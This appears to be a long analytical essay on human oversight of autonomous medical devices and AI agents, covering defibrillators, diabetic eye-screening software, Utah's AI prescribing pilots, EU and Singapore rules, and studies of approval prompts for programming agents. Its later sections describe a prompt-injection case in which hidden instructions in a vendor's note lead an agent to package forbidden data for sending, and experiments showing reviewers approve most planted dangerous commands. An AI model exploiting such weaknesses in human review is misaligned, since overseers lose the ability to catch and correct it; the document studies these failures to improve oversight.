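Japan has had both designs on sale since it approved fully automatic AEDs. Marukawa, Kaneko and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction of fully automatic external defibrillators in Japan and its challenges*, worried that rescuers trained on the older type would waste time looking for a button that isn't there, or receive a shock themselves. Tamashiro (2025), in *How to Operate and Function the Latest AEDs*, found both types among seven models sold in 2024 in Japan, which has 676,000 installed AEDs. Removing a confirmation step can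 therefore create a new risk while people still expect that step.

A veto makes more sense when the person holding it has information the machine lacks. Some patients at high risk of cardiac arrest wear a defibrillator that shocks them automatically unless they press a button. Anyone able to press it is conscious and usually does not need the shock. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* reports on 6,043 wearers, of whom 26 (0.4%) received an inappropriate shock. In 13 of those cases, the device had misread the signal and the patient had not pressed the button. If nobody acts, this device delivers the shock and an ordinary AED withholds it, but both leave the action to someone who is likely to be conscious.

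### Eye screening with no clinician reading the image

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Early treatment can prevent blindness, but about half of patients with diabetes do not see their eye doctor every year, according to an FDA official quoted in CLP's *FDA Clears AI-Based Device*. The IDx-DR software moved screening for the disease into the primary care clinic. On April 11, 2018, it became the first device the FDA authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

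A clinic employee takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the patient should see an eye specialist if the software detects more than mild retinopathy, and return in 12 months if it does not. If the photographs are too poor to analyze, the software returns no result, and the clinic must retest the patient or refer them.

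The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software to adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but never with retinopathy. The software works with only one camera model, the Topcon NW400, and does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease. A physician must order it and tell patients about any recommended referral, so a professional still handles what follows from the result.

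The FDA used the De Novo route and attached special controls. The maker must test accuracy under the expected conditions of use and measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. It must provide training in taking good photographs and show in human-factors testing that the training works. It also needs a protocol that defines which software changes could affect safety, so that those changes go back to the FDA. The controls do not require the maker to keep measuring accuracy after sale.

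### How accurate the software was

The company's main trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers at an independent center graded those images without seeing the software's results.

Of the 819 patients with usable results from both IDx-DR and the expert graders, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports 87.2% and 90.7% after correcting for the deliberate recruitment of patients with poorly controlled diabetes. Both sets of figures exceed the targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The sensitivity result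 is less certain because its confidence interval extends below the target, to about 82%. Sensitivity would have been 80.7% if all 35 patients without a completed expert grading had had the disease.

In ordinary use, fewer patients would probably have retinopathy than in the trial. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 do. The software would refer about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 94 healthy patients, so the chance that a referred patient has the disease is

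87 ÷ (87 + 94) ≈ 48%

The false alarms are tolerable because annual eye examinations are already recommended for these patients. The 13 missed patients matter more, because they receive the software's instruction to come back in a year and nobody checks the image in the meantime.

The FDA accepted that risk mainly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed. Repeating the screening helps mainly if the disease has worsened, because the software would probably repeat its mistake on an unchanged eye. When 24 people were each screened ten times, 23 got the same result every time. But the software detected every trial patient whose disease had reached level 43 on the standard severity scale, where "more than mild" starts at 35. The misses were therefore mostly milder cases, in which a year's delay does the least harm. The FDA also counted on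 patients' usual eye examinations, but half of patients do not go to them, which weakens that safeguard.

The rule for unreadable photographs also reduces the number of missed cases. Ten of the 38 trial patients whose images the software rejected had more than mild retinopathy. If the software had treated a poor image as a negative result, it would have missed 35 of 208 patients with the disease instead of 25 of 198.

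Later products have followed the same model. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt, which entered the American market in 2020. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS in November 2022 after a study of 531 people found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. The companies tested these systems on different patients, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The FDA has not widened IDx-DR's scope as it did for insulin pumps. A June 2022 update kept it limited to adults and one camera, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

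### Liability and uptake

No clinician reads the image, so someone else has to answer for a wrong result. The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. This is close to what the design view recommends, and it avoids blaming a nurse or family doctor for a judgment they didn't make. State AED laws similarly protect the rescuer, but they don't make the manufacturer take over the responsibility by contract.

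Liability gives the maker a reason to keep the software accurate, but it corrects errors more slowly than a supervisor would. A patient who loses sight years later would have to trace the harm to one screening result. The clinic is also unlikely to discover missed cases itself. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes that systems of this kind gain speed and access but lose continual feedback from clinicians. A regulator could restore some of that feedback by requiring experts to read a random sample of the images the software has cleared.

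Removing the supervisor has not made eye screening universal either. The manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have deployed IDx-DR, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), but that figure does not show how many patients are screened. If each clinic screened ten patients a week for 50 weeks, they would screen 500,000 a year, in a country where millions of people with diabetes miss their annual examination. The same article attributes the limits of screening in general to a shortage of ophthalmologists, patients who don't attend and doctors who don't refer them. Software in the clinic can help with attendance, but a patient with a positive result still needs a specialist.

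### Reporting scans without a radiologist

Europe went further in September 2026, when the company Vara received European certification for software that reports normal breast screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist. The certification covers 32 countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). Radiologists still review suspicious examinations, but the software works alone on the ones it classifies as normal, where its most serious error, a missed cancer, would occur. The same is true of IDx-DR, because a specialist examines the patients it refers but nobody examines the ones it clears. Whether this is acceptable for mammograms depends on how many cancers the software misses compared with radiologists, and on how far those cancers grow before the next screening.

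American companies are mostly pursuing software that drafts reports. The FDA gave its breakthrough designation to Aidoc's tool for preliminary chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced in November that it had received the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company more contact with the agency and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product. The radiologist still supervises software that drafts reports, and may approve a draft too readily.

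Radiologists have complained about the work of supervising. Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are false. His objection to this added checking could support either better tools or fewer checks, but it does not establish that a radiologist can safely stop looking at the scans.

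### When a scope limit is enough

Defibrillators and eye-screening software suggest that narrow permitted use can replace a supervisor when the task is bounded, the device can check its own input, and its default is safe when it cannot decide. Sedasys only partly met these conditions.

| | Task | Input the device can check | What happens if it stops or cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AED | Shock or no shock | Heart signal, unless movement distorts it | Rescuer continues chest compressions |
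| IDx-DR | Refer or rescreen | Quality of the photographs | Clinic retests or refers the patient |
| Sedasys | Adjust sedation throughout a procedure | Oxygen, breathing and responsiveness | Propofol stops, but the patient may still need rescue |

A safe default is the hardest of these to provide. An IDx-DR patient who gets no result is no worse off than before and can see a specialist. Sedasys had no equally safe default, so limiting it to healthy patients could not replace a rescuer. The AED is a less obvious case because failing to shock can be fatal, but the patient would probably die without the device anyway, and a mistaken shock to someone already in cardiac arrest rarely makes things worse. Regulators can so accept errors from an AED that they could not accept from a machine sedating a healthy person.

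A safe default does not help when the device gives a wrong result without signaling any uncertainty, as with the 25 patients whose disease IDx-DR missed. Such errors have to be rare, slow to cause harm or correctable at a later check. Missed retinopathy mostly meets this condition because the disease usually leaves time for another screening.

### Use outside the limits

A scope limit protects patients only if the device or a person enforces it. An AED enforces part of its own limit, since it will not shock a rhythm it classifies as unshockable, even if the user presses the button. IDx-DR can reject a blurred photograph, but it can't determine from an image that the patient is 15, already has a diagnosis of retinopathy, or came in because of blurred vision, so the clinic has to ask. The human check therefore happens when staff choose the patient instead of while the device is running, and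 the person doing it may not know why the limit matters.

American doctors may legally use a device beyond its label, as Virginia Mason did when it gave Sedasys to some sicker patients, and they may have good reasons to do so. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomized trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. A children's clinic might reasonably want the same benefit, but IDx-DR's label covers only adults, and the FDA's 2018 decision relied on no data from children.

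Use can also spread to new settings with a regulator's permission, and accuracy measured in one group of patients may not hold in another. IDx-DR has European certification, and *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* studied its use in Germany on patients admitted to a specialist diabetes hospital. These patients are likely to be sicker than the symptom-free people in the American trial.

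At Virginia Mason, a nurse was beside every off-label patient and could respond if breathing slowed, but a patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears outside its label goes home with a normal result. A maker that accepts liability for its readings has good reason to exclude off-label cases, which could leave the patient with neither a supervisor nor a company liable for the error. The safest limits are therefore the ones the device enforces. For example, the software could require the patient's age and diagnosis before it analyzes an image, and withhold the result if either falls outside the label. A hurried employee could still enter false information, but only deliberately, and the entry would leave a record that the maker or the FDA could audit.

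## Oversight rules written for AI agents

Rules for AI agents already use the three kinds of condition found in medical device approvals, but most of the general rules are voluntary or not yet in force. The most specific rules are in Utah, which lets AI systems prescribe certain drugs and requires physicians to check a fixed number of decisions before the checks become lighter.

| Demand | Kind of condition | Source of the rule | Status in December 2026 |
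|---|---|---|---|
| A person can override and stop the system | Supervision | EU AI Act | Delayed until December 2027 or later |
| The system keeps logs, and its maker monitors it after sale | Monitoring | EU AI Act | Delayed until December 2027 or later |
| A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions | Supervision | Singapore's framework | Voluntary |
| The agent can reach only the tools and data it needs | Scope | Singapore's framework | Voluntary |
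| AI companies hire outside auditors | Monitoring | White House accord | Voluntary, due December 31 |
| Large developers report serious incidents | Monitoring | California and New York laws | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York |
| The model accepts shutdown | Supervision | Microsoft's code | Draft |
| A physician checks early prescriptions | Supervision | Utah's agreements | Binding on the companies in the pilots |
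| The system handles only listed drugs or conditions | Scope | Utah's agreements | Binding on the companies in the pilots |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains the most detailed general rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to:

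- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The first three abilities concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two concern causal power. Under another article, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

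Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a test of whether overseers succeed, although the Act's risk management rules do require testing. The FDA is clearer in its 2023 guidance, where it asks device makers for results showing that relying on the user does control the risk.

A stop button is harder to design for an agent than for many machines. An agent halted halfway through moving a company's records may leave some of them in the old system and some in the new one. Its developer has to define a safe state for each kind of task, which for some tasks may mean finishing the current step before stopping.

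The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, but one that uses the same model to write software usually is not, however independently it works. Article 14 therefore does not cover many of the most independent agents.

The Act originally required compliance with Article 14 from August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On that timetable, no company has to comply yet.

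### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but unlike the EU AI Act, it deals specifically with agents.

Under the framework, an organization should first decide which tasks suit an agent, then restrict the tools and data the agent can reach. A person should give approval at important checkpoints, such as before the agent permanently deletes data or makes a payment. The organization should also test the agent before release, roll it out gradually and monitor it continuously.

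This order is close to the design view's recommendation. Under the framework, organizations should also check regularly whether human oversight is working. Such checks would produce the kind of evidence the Sedasys alarm-response study was supposed to provide, but the framework has no penalty for skipping them.

### American rules and company commitments

American rules for AI developers mostly provide for oversight of the company rather than the agent. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would hire external safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The standards are due by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets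 deadline for external auditor*.

These commitments are part of a "nonbinding accord", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. A company that misses a deadline would therefore not be breaking the law, though it would be breaking a public promise. The auditors also have to start work before the control standards are due, so at first they may have no common standard to audit against.

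The government's testing center may not be fully independent either. It is part of the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Some state laws set binding rules for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws depends on a person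 approving an agent's individual actions.

Companies set such rules themselves. In a framework for agents published in August 2025, Anthropic said that its programming agent, Claude Code, could read files freely by default but had to ask before changing anything. Users could give it standing permission for routine tasks. The default combined a scope limit with an approval prompt, and each standing permission loosened both.

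Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for how a model should behave. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These rules would protect a supervisor's power to intervene but would not help the supervisor notice when to intervene. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

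### Utah's first prescribing pilot

Utah's pilots apply supervision conditions to AI systems that make medical decisions. The state's AI office can agree to temporarily relax rules for a particular product. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first pilot lets Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026) describes it as one of the first large deployments of an autonomous AI agent in medicine. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

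A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent dose. It then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The agreement limits the software to renewing prescriptions for 192 listed drugs. It cannot renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. The list includes vitamin D, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Renewing some of these drugs without noticing failing kidneys or new heart disease could seriously harm a patient, so the list alone does not make the task low-risk.

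Supervision becomes lighter in three stages. For the first 250 patients, physicians approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterward, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a physician at any stage. Patients can also ask for a physician.

The later reviews are closer to monitoring conditions than to supervision. A physician who reads a case after the pharmacy has received the prescription may still reach the patient in time, but a monthly sample does not protect patients whose cases are not in it.

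Doctronic must log every decision point and report monthly on renewals, refusals, complaints and how often physicians agree with the software. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. In return, it will not discipline Doctronic for unlicensed practice, and it will not discipline a physician whose name appears on a renewal just for relying on the software. The protection for physicians partly answers Elish's concern about blaming a person who had little control. Patients who suffer harm can still sue.

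The pilot's duration is less clear. The agreement's 12 months began when the parties signed it, so without an extension the pilot would have ended in October 2026. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* instead describes a 12-month pilot that launched in January 2026.

### Early results and the tests between stages

Doctronic's results from the first five months came out in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as overdue laboratory tests. According to TechTarget, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the remaining 9%.

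Out of 1,000 requests, the software would therefore recommend about 720 renewals, and physicians would want to hold about 65 of them. In the final stage, a 5–10% sample would include only about three to six of those 65, and the reviewer would see them after the patient had the prescription. The sample could show that the software was getting worse, but reviewers would never see most of the disputed renewals.

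A disputed renewal is not necessarily dangerous. In a status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as ranging from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged the safeguards substantially limited the danger to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

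The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic has an obvious financial reason to want the automated service to succeed, though the $39 video visits with physicians that it also sells complicate that interest.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before the physicians reduce their oversight, including how often they agree with the software, but it doesn't specify what results are good enough. One benchmark is the share of requests the software approves, which is useful for judging efficiency but could reward a system for approving too many.

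A later Utah pilot has clearer tests. Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach over 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fail the first test if the state counted requests for more information as disagreements.

Legion can pass its first test with four disagreements but not five. If the cases are independent, software with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about 89% of the time, and software with a rate of 97% about 13% of the time. This rule is more practical than the one for Sedasys, under which a single missed alarm would have kept the anesthesia backup in place. But it treats all disagreements alike, so one dangerous renewal counts the same as a request for a routine blood test.

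### Physicians' objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately. The board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or stopped benefiting from the drug.

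The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that Doctronic had to show "consistent safety" before the next stage. Practicing specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and the board's role was only advisory. The state invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals.

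That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it did not resolve the board's objection to automated refills, which applies mainly to the later stages. The board could have helped set a pass mark for those stages if the state had consulted it before launch.

The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself establish safety. The physicians in the Doctronic pilot judged each prescription renewal from information the software had gathered. If the software fails to ask about a new symptom, the physician may approve the same unsafe renewal, and the case counts as agreement.

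A supervisor with a separate source of information could catch more of these errors. In May 2026, Utah considered whether to require access to the health record held by a patient's usual provider (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The memo compares the advantages of such access with the information prescribers normally have when they renew a drug. That comparison is fair because human prescribers do not always see the full record either, but a trial could still measure how often the record changes the decision.

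Supporters argue that the pilot is safer than leaving the legal position unclear. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that the pilot defines responsibility in advance and lets the state measure safety, access and cost. Physicians have a professional interest in keeping control of prescription decisions, much as anesthesiologists had in sedation. This interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not answer the objections about missing information.

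### Nolla Health and the first 100 patients

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and let Nolla Health's software issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service offers only topical treatments, to adults whose acne is not severe. The software chooses from preapproved treatments using facial photographs and structured medical information. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

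In Utah's Nolla pilot, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews later ones after the software has issued them. This second stage lasts until the 500th patient according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, but covers 500 patients according to ASCO AI in Oncology. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology defines the stages by number of patients and does not report a level of agreement that Nolla must reach to move from one stage to the next.

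Suppose that the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The same calculation as for Virginia Mason's zero rescues gives the highest error rate p still possible, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.030

The software could still be making a mistake in 3% of prescriptions, or 30 in every 1,000. More clean cases would give stronger assurance:

| Cases without an error | Review period | Highest error rate still possible |
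|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's first stage | 3.0% |
| 250 | Doctronic's first stage | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla's first two stages, on Bruce's count | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic's first two stages | 0.24% |

Physicians would need to review about 3,000 cases without finding an error to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence. The figures also assume that the physician recognizes every error. If Nolla's reviewers caught only 83% of errors, as the doctors did in Festor and colleagues' experiment, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.6% after 100 cases with no errors found.

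Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations. At exactly 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of no disagreement at all would be

0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017

or less than 2%. A completely clean first stage would therefore be surprising, and it might mean that the reviewers were approving prescriptions too readily. The state will need to examine what the disagreements were about, since two physicians can reasonably choose different creams.

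An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for treating acne. Most mistakes would probably cause irritated skin or leave the acne no better, and the patient could stop the treatment. The main exceptions are mistaking another skin condition for acne and prescribing acne drugs that are unsuitable during pregnancy. The same 100 error-free cases would be poor evidence that software could safely prescribe blood thinners. Most of the safety in the Nolla pilot comes from its limited scope, as it does with eye-screening software.

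Utah also changed the terms on liability and auditing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for medical harm caused by the software, and the state reviews those terms before launch. Nolla can share patient data with state-vetted auditors to check its results, whereas Doctronic's first published results came from its own physicians. Nolla's 12-month test starts when the service opens, so a delayed launch does not shorten it.

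### The FDA's position

Utah can relax its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review, and whether federal law allows an AI system to prescribe at all. The agreement makes Nolla responsible for any permits it needs from other agencies, so it does not answer either question.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Federal law exempts some of this software from device regulation if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images. The revised guidance gave developers more freedom to offer a single recommendation instead of a list of options, but the exemption still depends on a professional being involved in the decision.

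Nolla's software probably falls outside the exemption because it deals directly with patients and uses photographs of their faces. Doctronic's software does not analyze medical images, but after the first stage no professional reviews its decisions before the pharmacy receives them. The FDA could still choose not to enforce its device rules against low-risk products.

In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had authorized by then. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot to treat depression, first as a prescription product and then in versions with less professional involvement. This resembles the gradual easing in Utah, but the FDA was asking, before any such product was on the market, what evidence each step would need.

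### Proposals to license medical AI

Some reformers would treat medical AI more like a practitioner than a device. Federal law requires that a drug's prescription come from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House in January 2025, would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if a state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Utah's pilots have state permission, but under the bill their AI systems would also need FDA approval or clearance.

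In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) propose a broader change, with the licensing of clinicians as a model. They argue that device regulation suits software with a narrow purpose better than AI that can handle many clinical tasks. A doctor passes examinations, works under supervision and then practices within a defined scope, and a licensing board can later restrict or withdraw the license. Utah's stages already resemble a short period of supervised training.

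Licensing would let a regulator expand an AI system's duties gradually, without treating each new task as a new product. It would also give someone continuing authority over the system after the first test. But a medical license relies on assumptions about people that may not hold for software. A doctor who can diagnose a difficult case can usually manage an easy one, while an AI system may fail on a simple case that differs slightly from its training data. A fault in a widely used system could also affect patients everywhere it is used at once, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

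Software can also change quickly. A license would need to specify which version passed the tests and which updates require retesting, as the FDA's controls for IDx-DR already do.

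## Whether the medical experience applies to AI agents

Methods for supervising medical devices, such as limiting what a machine can do and testing whether its supervisor notices failures, apply well to AI agents. The most encouraging medical result is that attentive staff at Virginia Mason could correct problems Sedasys left to them, but this applies poorly to agents. In three experiments with ordinary displays, people supervising agents failed to stop or fix more than half of the problems that researchers had planted.

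### How people use approval prompts

Most of the data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analyzed millions of interactions from a period when the agent's default was to ask before it acted. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

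Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. It argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. This interpretation is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were catching dangerous actions. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also seem to supervise harder work less. Among businesses that build on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

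Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, however, perhaps because a plan describes the whole task and comes up less often.

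The settings people choose are better evidence. About 62% of users have at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run programs or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes the same problem with the company's Codex agent. Frustrated users switch to unrestricted access, write rules that allow too much, or approve commands they do not fully understand.

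A burdensome safeguard is more dangerous for users of programming agents than for users of the MiniMed 670G insulin pump. People who tired of the pump's demands stopped using its automation, whereas users of programming agents keep using the automation but stop supervising it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others. The survey does not show why, though heavy users may hear about more incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything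 automatically.

### Whether reviewers notice planted errors

Anthropic's August announcement also describes an experiment on what manual approval catches. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

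The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary developers. People who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may exaggerate the decline. Anthropic was also promoting an automated alternative. But even if developers on real projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

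The alternative is "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews risky actions. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more. The classifier did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible only if they review those changes much more carefully than the testers did.

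Anyone who reads the prompt can see a clearly dangerous command, but other forbidden requests can look harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer needs to know how the agent made the file to recognize the problem.

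The experiment gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
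| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organizing the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference was compatible with no effect. Reviewers took twice as long with the best display as with the simplest one, so someone who answered 50 prompts a day would spend about 28 minutes on them instead of 14. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. A person who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably catch a smaller share of them.

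Checking does not help much if the person checks the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning faulty code that passed the available tests. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They did some extra checking in 65 cases, but examined a risk related to the code's intended behavior in only 40. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

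An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop fits the FDA's concern about complacency.

Better displays can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Results were better in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), where eight people missed an existing error in only 5 of 40 trials. In three of those five, they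 had noticed something odd but expected the agent to correct itself.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

The FDA's advisory panel on Sedasys wanted one person whose only job was to watch the machine and manage the patient's airway. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on teams made up entirely of AI agents.

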